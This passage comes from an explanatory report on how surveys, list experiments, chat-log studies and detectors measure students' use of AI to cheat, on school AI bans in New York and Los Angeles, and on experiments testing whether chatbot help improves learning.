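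Neither statement specifies what the AI does. A teen who pictures it explaining photosynthesis and a parent who pictures it writing a lab report could give opposite answers even if they agree about both uses. Klein's article also uses different wording for the two groups, describing "using AI for school assignments" for teens and relying on it "to complete school assignments" for parents. Common Sense Media uses the word "unacceptable" for the negative view, where Klein uses "unethical".

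Parents' answers can depend a lot on how a survey describes the use of AI. In the fall of 2025, 58% of parents told Pew that they would be okay with their teen getting help with schoolwork from chatbots. Weeks later, 52% told Common Sense Media that using AI for assignments was unethical and should have consequences. Those shares add up to 110%, so if both are accurate for the same population, at least 10% of parents hold both views. A parent could consistently hold both by welcoming help but objecting to a chatbot doing the whole assignment.

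### Acceptable, ethical and not cheating

Pew asked what is *acceptable*, RAND asked what is *cheating*, and Common Sense Media asked what is *unethical* and deserves consequences. A teen can answer these questions differently about the same act.

Cheating usually means breaking the rules of an assignment or passing off someone else's work as one's own. People can disapprove of an act without considering it cheating. In RAND's survey, 67% of students said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, and nearly 80% said that using it to understand an assignment is not cheating, so at least about 46% must have said both. Heather Schwartz of RAND has a similar worry. She told Prothero that even a beautiful explanation of how to start a problem removes the step of working that out. Her objection is about learning, so it applies equally when the teacher has given permission.

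Pope said that some students cheat because assignments feel like pointless busywork or because they have too much homework. A student in that position might call copying an answer cheating and still consider it acceptable.

Ethical objections to AI can also have nothing to do with school rules. When McClain and colleagues asked teens why AI would be bad for society, some mentioned its effect on the environment. A teen with that objection could call AI use unethical even on an assignment that requires it.

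The 52% who want AI encouraged can't be compared directly with the 23% who accepted ChatGPT for essays or the 45% who call getting answers cheating. The first figure is about AI in general, the second is about using one program for one task, and the third is about whether an act counts as cheating. Pew's question on how often students cheat with chatbots is closest to RAND's because both mention cheating, but only RAND's specifies the act.

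### Rules that students know about

Only about a third of middle and high school students told RAND that their school had a rule about using AI for homework. The rest said there was no rule, they didn't know of one, or it depended on the teacher. K-12 Dive reports that 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permits AI for homework. If those students are among the third with a schoolwide rule, roughly a quarter of all middle and high school students have a rule that bans or limits it.

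That is far below the 33% of teens who told NORC a few months later that their school allows AI and they understand the rules. Some schools may have changed their policies in between, but the questions also differed. RAND asked about homework and let students answer that the rule depends on the teacher. Students with both strict and permissive teachers would probably have chosen that answer, but might have told NORC that their school allows AI.

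Students hear about AI rules more often than the RAND figure might suggest. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, the March 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, three-quarters said their school had discussed what they can and cannot use AI for. Klein cites a survey of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders, taken in December and January, in which 78% said high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, and 73% said the same of students in grades 6 to 8.

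These results are compatible with RAND's. A teacher can explain what is allowed in one course even if the school has no schoolwide rule. A lesson on responsible use may also cover accuracy and privacy but not whether students may use ChatGPT to edit an essay.

RAND found in a survey that students used AI more for schoolwork if their school allowed it and they weren't worried about its effect on their critical thinking. This doesn't show that permission caused the extra use, because schools where many students already use AI may be more inclined to allow it, and heavy users may be more likely to check what their school permits.

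### The fear of an accusation

In RAND's survey, 64% of high school students said they worried about being accused of using AI to cheat. They worried more than middle schoolers did, and Prothero attributes this to high schoolers more often saying that the rules depend on the teacher and that their teachers check for AI. That explanation is plausible, but high schoolers also use AI more and have more at stake in their grades, and the published results can't separate these causes.

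The 64% also doesn't measure how many students have done something wrong. A student who has never used ChatGPT can worry that a teacher will mistake a polished essay for a chatbot's, and some teens say teachers have wrongly flagged their work. Other students may worry because they used AI in a way they consider honest but a teacher might not. When the rules are unclear, even students who want to follow them can't be sure they have.

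An even higher share of college students, 86%, think teachers are checking. Most college students also told RAND that the rules depend on the teacher. Each teacher's rule is still binding in that teacher's course, so the University of Virginia commentary goes too far in concluding that this amounts to having "no real rules at all". But a student with five teachers may have five rules to remember, and can break one by carrying over a habit that another teacher encourages.

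### One essay under three rules

Suppose a tenth grader has to write an essay on whether Macbeth is to blame for his own downfall. Her teacher might set any of three rules. The first bans AI entirely. The second allows AI only for finding sources and for arguing against the student's own thesis, both of which Robb suggested to Prothero as possible rules. The third allows any use of AI as long as students attach a record of the conversation.

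| What the student does with a chatbot | No AI | Sources and counterarguments only | Anything, with the record attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the assignment means by "tragic flaw" | Forbidden | Forbidden, read literally | Allowed |
| Asks for five possible theses | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Asks for articles about the play | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Asks for the best case against her thesis | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
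| Has it correct the grammar in her draft | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Has it write the essay and attaches the record | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Has it write the essay and hides the record | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first two rows are uses that most students in RAND's survey said were not cheating, but both violate the first rule. A student who uses AI to brainstorm, sincerely believing it isn't cheating, could therefore still be accused of cheating.

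The second rule allows more but is harder to interpret. A teacher who wrote it probably didn't mean to stop anyone from asking what a phrase means. The student has to decide whether to follow the wording or the likely intention, and Robb thinks students fill this kind of gap for themselves. If she asks for articles and the chatbot also summarizes them, she has to make the same choice.

The third rule allows the use that teens most often reject. In 2024, 54% of teens who had heard of ChatGPT said that using it to write essays was not acceptable. But a teacher might permit this so that the class can look for weaknesses in the chatbot's argument. The essay in the last row could be word for word the same as the one in the row above, but it counts as cheating because the student conceals the record.

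If the teacher sets no rule, the school's general policy on handing in other people's work may cover the last two rows, but it is unlikely to include much about grammar or theses. About half of students answered "it depends" when RAND asked about writing, which is accurate for students whose teacher has set no rule.

### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on generative AI. New York City's moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment, for the 2026–27 school year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles restricted access for students in every grade.

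New York City Public Schools bars software with student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on AI. Beyond those lessons, they can use AI only in career programs or in one of five pilot projects. The district exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and lets English learners keep tools they need. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

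The pilots' rules can be very specific. Students in the pilot of Edia, a math tool, may use it for 20 minutes a week in class but never for homework, so they can't use it at home for a hint they could get in class.

Los Angeles students aged 13 and older could previously use approved AI tools after completing a lesson on digital citizenship and reviewing the district's policy, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. A new restriction removed that option for the year. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the restriction applies to district-owned devices. A student who uses ChatGPT on her own phone at home is therefore outside the ban, and whether she is cheating still depends on her teacher's rule. Some students also get around blocks on school equipment by switching to personal devices.

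New York's position has also changed more than once. The district blocked ChatGPT on its networks soon after its release in late 2022, then reversed course and set up an AI policy office. A new ban has followed, so today's eighth graders have been through all three changes since fourth grade.

Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, doubts that a district can switch off generative AI completely. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), he says a "ban" probably means turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems for students. But generative AI is also part of some predictive text, translation and presentation software. Lee expects odd cases where nobody knows whether the policy covers a tool.

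A student who searches Google for quotations from *Macbeth* may get an AI-written summary without asking for one. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries, but students can hardly avoid reading them at the top of the page. It would be strange to call reading a summary cheating, though a student who copies it into an essay has done much the same as one who copies from ChatGPT.

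Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that urges caution about AI in schools, calls it "a lazy argument" to say schools shouldn't try to ban AI because it is everywhere. She has a point, since a rule can be useful without covering every case, and removing a chatbot from school laptops at least makes the school's position clear. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, also sees good reasons for restrictions but would rather have individual schools or communities set them than large districts. That would let rules fit local views better, but they would vary more between schools.

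Other districts may follow. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge calling for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). In Los Angeles, a committee has until next year to develop recommendations for the board, LAist reports. New York has asked a coalition that includes students, parents and teachers to make recommendations in April 2027.

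## Other ways of measuring AI cheating

Recent estimates of the share of undergraduates who cheat with AI range from about 6% to 24%, depending on how researchers ask. For US teens, the nearest equivalents are surveys of how many take answers from AI, surveys of cheating in general, and records of what students type into chatbots on school devices.

Most of these methods show either what a student did or what the teacher allowed, but a researcher would need to know both to count AI cheating properly.

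### Teens who take answers from AI

In the NORC survey behind Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 25% of teens who use AI for schoolwork said they use its answers as they are, and 31% said they reword them. Of the uses surveyed, these two are the most likely to be cheating, because the student contributes at most the wording. Between 31% and 56% of teens who use AI for schoolwork do at least one of the two, depending on how many do both. This is equivalent to 22% to 39% of all teens.

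That range isn't a cheating rate. The questionnaire for *Teens in the AI Era* doesn't use the word "cheat" or include a question about whether a teacher allowed a particular use. Teens were probably more honest because they could tick "use it as-is" without admitting to cheating. But the range includes teens whose teacher let them look up answers with Gemini, and it leaves out some who cheated, such as a student who has ChatGPT suggest a thesis when the teacher has banned AI.

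When NORC asked teens what they usually do first if they are stuck, 10% said they turn to an AI app or tool. Another 12% search the internet with an AI summary available, while 65% try to solve the problem themselves or ask someone for help. So many teens who take answers from AI probably try something else first.

NORC drew 682 of the teens from its probability panel, with a cumulative response rate of 11.7%, about ten times Pew's. The other 335 came from a company that recruits volunteers online, which is a weakness compared with Pew's sample. NORC adjusted their weights to reduce bias, but volunteers for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the figures for AI use could still be somewhat high.

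### High school cheating before and after ChatGPT

Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford have used anonymous surveys to study all kinds of cheating among high school students. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, Spector (2023) reported that 60% to 70% of students admitted to at least one cheating behavior in the previous month. The share had stayed about the same, or fallen slightly, since ChatGPT came out.

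*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) gives results from three high schools surveyed before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cheating remained "relatively stable", though some of the behaviors students reported changed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed this with *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, a survey of 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after the release. They concluded that the spread of AI had not altered patterns of academic integrity at schools.

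Some students surely don't admit to cheating even in an anonymous survey, so the true rate is probably higher than 60% to 70%. Underreporting matters less for the trend, as long as students were about equally reluctant to admit cheating before and after ChatGPT came out. The surveys are good evidence that cheating was very common before chatbots, and that ChatGPT didn't quickly lead large numbers of honest students to cheat.

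They are weaker evidence that chatbots have had no effect. Suppose that 65 of every 100 students copied a classmate's homework at least once a month before ChatGPT, and that 30 of them later switched to copying from ChatGPT. The number who cheat at least once a month would still be 65, even if those 30 went from cheating on one assignment a month to ten.

The result is from spring 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release and about midway between the Pew surveys in which 13% and then 26% of teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. If 20% of students had used it by that spring, and half of those had cheated with it, 10% of students would have cheated with ChatGPT. But about two-thirds of them would probably have cheated in some other way without it, so the total would have risen by only 3 or 4 points. Use has roughly doubled again since then, and the result can't show what happened to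 cheating after that spring.

### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive act is without asking anyone to admit to it. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and show the first a list of harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses for reading". The second group sees the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "I used AI to cheat". Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them, not which ones.

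If the first group averages 2.10 true statements and the second averages 2.45, the difference is the estimate:

2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, or 35%

In groups of 1,000, the totals would be 2,100 and 2,450. Because students got their lists at random, the harmless statements should account for about 2,100 in both groups, so the extra 350 must come from students who cheated. But nobody can tell whether a particular student who answered "3" cheated.

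*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to AI models instead of people, explains that the method assumes the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others and that people report their total truthfully. Both assumptions can fail. If a tenth of the second group felt uneasy at the mention of cheating and undercounted their true statements by one, the estimate would fall from 35% to 25%.

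*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used a list experiment with undergraduates in their second year or above. Newton recruited them in August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One group of 616 saw six harmless statements, and another group of 640 saw the same six plus a statement that they had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. Newton then asked the first group directly whether they had cheated with AI.

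Nguyen and Goto had used the same design in Vietnam, and Newton gives their results for comparison.

| Study | Group | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto | Vietnamese undergraduates | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| Newton | UK undergraduates | 8.9% | 21.9% |
| Newton | UK undergraduates who use AI tools | 11.0% | 26.4% |

The list experiments produced estimates about two and a half times as high as those from direct questions. Presumably, most students who cheat won't say so, even in an anonymous survey. The similar results in two very different countries make this explanation more convincing, but both studies could share a flaw.

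The list estimates are also imprecise, because the number of people who wear glasses or like winter varies by chance between the two groups. Newton's 21.9% has a standard error of 6.48 points, or a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 35%. The gap between his direct and indirect results is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so it is only just statistically significant.

Some of the gap could also come from doubt about what counts as cheating, rather than concealment. Newton's direct question had three answers: yes, no, and "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating". The last was chosen by 9.4% of students. Unsure students in the list group had no such option and had to either count the statement about cheating or leave it out. If all of them would have counted it, the comparable direct figure is 18.3% (8.9% + 9.4%), which is less than 4 points below the list estimate.

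Newton also asked the students who had received the direct question to describe what they had done. The most common theme was planning and getting started (44 comments), ahead of having AI write the main content (29). One dyslexic student who had AI turn notes into a first draft called it cheating, while a student who had ChatGPT plan an essay did not. A list experiment gives students more privacy, but they can still define cheating differently.

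Some people also misunderstand the task. In a pilot, Newton tested participants' attention by asking how many of six statements were true. Only one was, "I am a living human being", but many participants entered its position in the list, 5, instead of 1. Newton reworded the instructions and added an example before collecting the main data. Such confusion can distort the averages even when people answer honestly.

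Answering "7" would have revealed that all seven statements were true of a student, so Newton combined 0 and 7 into a single answer and counted everyone who chose it as 0. Each student whose true total was 7 therefore lowered the estimate by about 1 percentage point (7 ÷ 640). There were probably very few such students, because only one student in the other group said that all six harmless statements were true.

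### A larger survey and a lower estimate

A much larger study found less cheating. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in spring 2024 and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. In an interview with Maya L. Kapoor for the university, Chirikov said they used an indirect method to make honest answers easier. At least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, since about two-thirds used AI.

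Newton's estimate for AI users is 26.4%, nearly three times as high as 9%, and even the bottom of its range, about 12%, is higher. Chirikov calls his figures conservative because students had to recognize that what they did was not allowed. That can't explain the difference, since the students in Newton's estimate had to do the same.

The universities may differ in how much opportunity they give students to cheat. In Newton's sample, 91% of students had written coursework such as essays and 55% had unsupervised online exams. Chirikov's team found more AI cheating outside science, technology, engineering and math, so the mix of subjects could also matter. Paid participants on Prolific may also not be typical of UK students. Newton's sample had too few students aged 20 or under, though reweighting the direct answers by age barely changed the result (9.2% instead of 8.9%).

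Chirikov's study also found that 26% of daily AI users had cheated with AI, compared with 7% of monthly users. If those rates stayed the same and daily users grew from, for example, 20% to 50% of these two groups combined, the proportion who cheat would rise from about 11% to 17%. But Chirikov told Kapoor that nobody knows whether frequent use leads to cheating or students inclined to cheat use AI more often. In the second case, new daily users might cheat less than existing ones.

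*Randomized response* protects students in another way. In one version, each student secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands on heads and tells the truth if it lands on tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 of those 60 points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half of students who answered truthfully, so about 20% of them cheated. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) applied a randomized response technique to unauthorized AI use in exams, with 498 students at a large European university. With that many students, the coin version would have a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so this kind of privacy also makes the estimate less precise.

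### What students type into chatbots

Researchers can also study chat records, which don't depend on students' memory or honesty. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analyzed 574,740 academic conversations from an 18-day period. The Decoder reports that they came from users with university email addresses. In about 47% of the conversations, students sought answers or content with little further engagement. Some asked for answers to multiple-choice questions or for a text to be rewritten to avoid plagiarism detection. Anthropic said many others had legitimate purposes, such as asking about a concept or making a study guide.

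The 47% is a share of conversations, not of students. If one student had 47 conversations asking for quick answers and 53 others each had one long discussion, 47% of the conversations would be requests for quick answers, but they would come from fewer than 2% of the students. Computer science students were also overrepresented, making up 38.6% of the users compared with 5.4% of US students.

Even a complete record of a chatbot conversation doesn't show whether the teacher allowed the student to use AI that way. *How Do I ...?* (2026) analyzed the conversations of 203 students who used a chatbot for graded programming assignments in a US university course on AI. The course encouraged them to use it freely and didn't penalize them for how they used it. A student who pasted in an assignment and asked for the code was therefore within the rules, but the same conversation would be evidence of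 cheating in a course that banned AI.

In that course, and in an engineering course at a UK university, students most often asked procedural questions, such as "how do I do this?" The 41 engineering students could see the solutions to their practice tasks without using the chatbot, so they had little reason to ask it for answers. Students with a graded worksheet due the next morning might behave differently.

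Researchers also have to classify the conversations. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) cites a warning that language models can be unreliable at sorting educational conversations when a category depends on context, so researchers need to check them on each new task. Judging whether a student wants an explanation or just an answer depends on context. The same paper describes an analysis of the US programming course in which students whose messages contained more pasted assignment text tended to get lower grades. But nothing significantly predicted grades in a broader model from that analysis, so pasted text is at best a weak sign that a student isn't doing the work.

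### Records from school devices

For younger students, the largest set of records comes from Securly, which sells internet filtering and monitoring to school districts. Education Week (2026) reported that roughly one in five student interactions with AI on school technology involved "cheating, self-harm, bullying, and other problematic behaviors". That figure covers all of these behaviors, so it is not a cheating rate.

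Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* reports that the system blocked or flagged at least one request in 241,519 conversations, or about 20%, under the school district's own policies. A district that blocks requests for essays will have more of these conversations than one that allows them, even if their students ask for the same things. A blocked request is also only an attempt, so it doesn't show that AI completed an assignment. The figure could also miss cheating, because a student can break a teacher's rule with a request that the district permits.

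Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) extends the data to 17 April 2026 and covers 1,454 districts. About 78% of the conversations were judged appropriate. The total works out at only about 11 conversations per district per day, including weekends and holidays. Pew found that 28% of teens use a chatbot daily, which would be 280 students in a single high school of 1,000. Some districts may have started monitoring partway through the period, but that can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

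Most of what teens do with chatbots must therefore happen where Securly can't record it. In NORC's survey, about a quarter of the teens who use AI for schoolwork had switched to a personal device after finding a tool blocked at school. Students who plan to cheat have the most reason to use their own phones, so school records probably understate how much of students' AI use is cheating.

### What teachers see

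Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), published in June, covered 545 K-12 teachers. Of these, 55% said the statement "AI is mostly just a shortcut that students use to avoid doing more work" described their views extremely or very well. Most also agreed that AI makes it harder to assess what students know (57%) and that it is eroding trust between students and teachers (59%).

These results show how worried teachers are, not how many students cheat. Ipsos didn't ask teachers how many of their students had cheated or how many they had caught, and a student can take a shortcut without breaking a rule. The poll also included many teachers of young children, with 47% teaching first to fifth grade and only about a third teaching each pair of high school grades. On the question about shortcuts, 15% said they didn't have enough experience with AI to judge. Excluding them and the few who skipped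 the question raises the 55% to 65%.

Some teachers have responded by changing the work they set. In the poll, 39% said they require more assignments to be done by hand, the same share require more to be done in class, and 16% assign less homework because of AI. An assistant professor of school psychology who surveyed 303 educators and other school staff in Wisconsin argues in Fortune (2026) that schools need to ask whether there is evidence of learning as well as whether students cheated.

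Teachers can also measure cheating indirectly by comparing students' supervised work with their unsupervised work. Serrano, a professor at Brown University, did this for one class by holding an exam in person. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* concludes that half of the students' apparent knowledge disappeared once they couldn't use AI.

A fall that large is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show how many students cheated. An average that drops from 90 to 45 could mean that half the class learned nothing, or that everyone learned half as much as their earlier scores suggested. Students may also do worse in person because of nerves, time pressure or not having their notes. Comparing the results with those from the same exams in years before ChatGPT would help separate these effects from AI's.

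### How detectors go wrong

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. They make two kinds of mistake, missing AI text and flagging human text. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

- It flags 80 of the 100 AI essays.
- It also flags 18 of the 900 honest ones.

That makes 98 flagged essays, 18 of them honest. A teacher who treats every flag as proof will be wrong about almost one in five flagged essays, even though the detector wrongly flags only one honest essay in 50.

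The total of 98 is very close to the true number of AI essays, but only because the 20 that the detector missed and the 18 it wrongly flagged nearly cancel out. With the same detector and a different amount of cheating, the results would look like this:

| AI essays per 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 55% |
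| 100 | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 300 | 240 | 14 | 6% |

Flags are therefore least trustworthy in classes where few students use AI. In the first row, the detector's estimate of AI use is also nearly twice the true level.

Students can make detectors less reliable by disguising AI text. Chirikov told Kapoor that newer detectors are better, but that services called humanizers rewrite AI text to look human. If humanizers cut the detector's catch rate from 80% to 40%, it would flag only 40 of the 100 AI essays but still flag 18 honest ones, so 31% of the flagged essays would be honest. It would also be least likely to catch the students who took the most care to hide their cheating.

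Errors also add up over a school year. If each essay has a 2% chance of a false flag, a student who writes 20 honest essays has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). This assumes the errors are random. If a detector tends to misjudge certain styles of writing, it will falsely flag some students repeatedly and others rarely or never.

These error rates are only illustrative. In a review of earlier research, Newton calls detectors "largely accurate" but says that students can bypass them and teachers can't independently verify the results. He considers the risk of false positives unacceptably high. Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a detector, because a program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the 1,000 essays, 900 of which are honest.

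Teachers are divided on how far to trust detectors. In the Ipsos poll, 36% of all teachers called them very or somewhat reliable, 21% called them unreliable, and 42% had never used one. Among those who had, about 63% thought them reliable (36 ÷ 57). Only 13% of teachers with experience of detectors rely on them a lot to decide whether work is a student's own, and 48% don't rely on them for this at all. These figures don't measure how accurate detectors are, since a teacher who never learns who wrote an essay can't tell whether the detector was right.

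Disciplinary records are likely to understate cheating even more, because a case begins only if a teacher suspects something and decides to pursue it. Newton cites research in which markers who suspected AI text weren't confident enough to pursue a misconduct investigation. Chirikov adds that AI use takes longer to prove than plagiarism, for which evidence is easier to collect. If teachers reported a quarter of the 98 flagged essays, and couldn't tell which were honest, the school would record about 25 cases, even though AI wrote 100 of the essays. Four or five of those cases would be against innocent students. Recorded cases could rise because more students are cheating, or only because the school has bought a detector.

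### Where the measures agree and conflict

| Measure | Group | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI's answer as it is | US teens, 2026 | About 18% | Includes permitted use |
| Uses AI's answer as it is or rewords it | US teens, 2026 | 22% to 39% | Includes permitted use |
| Any cheating in the past month, with or without AI | US high school students, 2023 | 60% to 70% | Too low, if students hide cheating |
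| Admits to cheating with AI | UK undergraduates, 2024 | 9% | Too low |
| Cheating with AI, list experiment | UK undergraduates, 2024 | 22% | Could be wrong by 13 points either way |
| Cheating with AI, indirect method | Undergraduates at 20 universities, 2024 | At least 6% | Too low |

All the studies that measured both AI use and AI cheating found that use was far more common. In Newton's survey, 81% of students used AI tools and an estimated 22% cheated with them. In Chirikov's, about two-thirds used AI and at least 6% cheated with it. So figures for AI use, such as Pew's 54%, are a poor estimate of how many students cheat.

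The list experiments produce higher estimates of cheating than the direct questions, as expected when students have more privacy. The 16-point gap between the two indirect estimates for undergraduates is harder to explain. Until someone uses the same method on both populations, it is safer to say that between one in 16 and one in three undergraduates cheated with AI in 2024 than to choose a single figure.

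The high school surveys, the alarmed teachers and the 59% of teens who think AI cheating happens at least somewhat often at their school can all be right, even though the surveys seem to conflict with the other two. The same students may be cheating as before ChatGPT, but using AI to do it more often and in ways teachers find harder to detect. The high school surveys also ended in 2024, while teachers and teens gave their views in 2025 and 2026, after AI use had grown considerably.

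## Whether chatbot help improves learning

Pew asked teens how helpful chatbots had been "for completing your schoolwork", and nearly half of those who had used chatbots this way chose one of the top two ratings. But a student who finishes a worksheet with help may not be able to do the next one alone. To measure learning, researchers have to test students without the chatbot and compare them with students who never had it. Several experiments have done this, and the results depend heavily on what the chatbot did for the student.

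### What students believe

Many students think AI is bad for their thinking. When RAND asked in February 2025 whether using it for schoolwork damages critical thinking, 54% agreed, and by December 67% did. Prothero reports that the share rose from 48% to 68% among middle schoolers and from 55% to 65% among high schoolers. Among college students, it was 70% in December.

The California School Boards Association's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 60% of students who use AI believe that it does harm, compared with 78% of those who don't use it. Since 62% of students used AI for homework, about 37% of all students (62% × 60%) used it despite believing that it does harm. The gap between users and nonusers may exist because worry keeps some students from using AI, or because users are reluctant to think badly of their own habit.

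Heather Schwartz of RAND cautioned that "just thinking it harms your critical thinking isn't proof" that it does. RAND asked for opinions and did not test anyone's thinking.

### Answers, hints or no chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two math chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The journal PNAS published the study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025. A working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

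The school places students in its ordinary classes at random. The researchers then assigned about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 to one of three groups:

- GPT Base was a chat window like ChatGPT's, running OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Its instructions were to help the student solve the problem, and it typically gave the solution if asked.
- GPT Tutor used the same model and window, but its instructions were to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.
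- The control group had only textbooks and notes.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023, which together covered about 15% of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced with the resources their group was allowed, then took an exam without laptops or notes. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Independent graders marked both the practice and the exam, and both counted toward students' grades.

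| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The scores for the two chatbot groups are the control group's averages plus the estimated effect of each chatbot. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 points out of 100. Given the margin of error, the true loss could be as small as 1 point or as large as 10. A loss of 5 points would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

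Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher on practice problems than students with a textbook, but about the same on the exam, give or take about 3 points. The tutor's hints prevented most or all of the harm but did not improve learning.

Students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam scores, though it hadn't. A teen could therefore honestly tell Pew that a chatbot was extremely helpful even if they had learned less with it than they would have without it.

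### Copying or wrong answers

GPT Base gave away answers, and they were often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Either flaw could have lowered exam scores.

Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that students with GPT Base did especially badly on exam problems resembling the practice problems where it made errors of logic, by far its most common kind of mistake. They should have done so if those errors had misled them. Students most often just asked for the answer, and the researchers concluded that they had used the chatbot as a crutch. That is the likelier explanation, although the study didn't randomly assign students to copy or not.

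The distinction matters because GPT-4 is an old model, and current chatbots rarely fail at high school math. The researchers' estimates can be used to predict the effect of a version of GPT Base that never made a mistake:

- It would raise practice scores by about 36 points, instead of 14.
- It would lower exam scores by about 3.5 points, instead of a little over 5.

The second estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so there might be no loss. But better chatbots would probably make students' homework look much better without a matching improvement in what they can do alone.

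### Explaining the work or doing it

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the wider evidence in November 2026. Their repository of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers at the end of June, and they identified 52 strong enough to test cause and effect. The group's March review, SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, included only 20 such papers.

Many experiments did not meet the review's standard. Of the 868 papers the researchers added after the March review, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment, and only 32 made it into the review. An AI model did much of the initial screening, so the review may have missed some good studies.

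Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article about the review, Sarah Schwartz (2026) emphasizes that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

The trials with school-age students included these:

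| Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 122 in high school, Belgium and Spain | Chatbot that gave step-by-step reasoning vs. the solution alone | Better performance with the reasoning |
| 344 aged 14 and 15, England | Chatbot vs. taking notes on the same texts | Better understanding and memory with notes |
| 90 in 10th grade, Taiwan | ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks guiding questions, vs. feedback from classmates or no extra activity | Higher scores for argument and critical thinking with Study Mode |
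| 1,423 in grades 7 and 8, Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini vs. standard lessons | Higher math scores with Gemini |
| 58 in high school, US | Interactive AI textbook vs. ordinary digital textbook | Higher scores with AI, immediately and 3 to 7 days later |

The Taiwanese result is evidence that AI doesn't always harm critical thinking, though the trial was small and Study Mode is designed to make students reason. In England, students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, although they learned least with it. The gain in Sierra Leone was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. But Google helped run the trial, which tested its own product, and teachers set the objectives and led class discussions.

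A chatbot doesn't always have to withhold answers for students to learn. In one trial that Walker and colleagues reviewed, 199 US college students practiced with different kinds of chatbot feedback. They did better on a later test when the chatbot immediately gave the right answer and explained it than when it began with encouragement and hints. Students may learn from an answer and explanation if they read both, but those who only want to finish can skip the explanation.

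Another trial, with 211 US undergraduates, compared generative AI with traditional resources for learning an unfamiliar technical topic. Students who used AI knew more immediately afterward and a week later. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had AI draft their essays. But the students chose how to use AI, so the ones who asked for explanations might already have been more interested in the topic.

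### AI tutors in Tennessee

Two large trials tested AI tutors in middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The first, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned more than 6,000 students to practice math on a computer program with or without an AI tutor. It also required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A week later, all the students took a test.

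The AI tutor helped students correct their mistakes during practice, but it slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions. It did not improve overall performance on the delayed test. Students who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule did somewhat better on material they had practiced, but that gain was only marginally significant.

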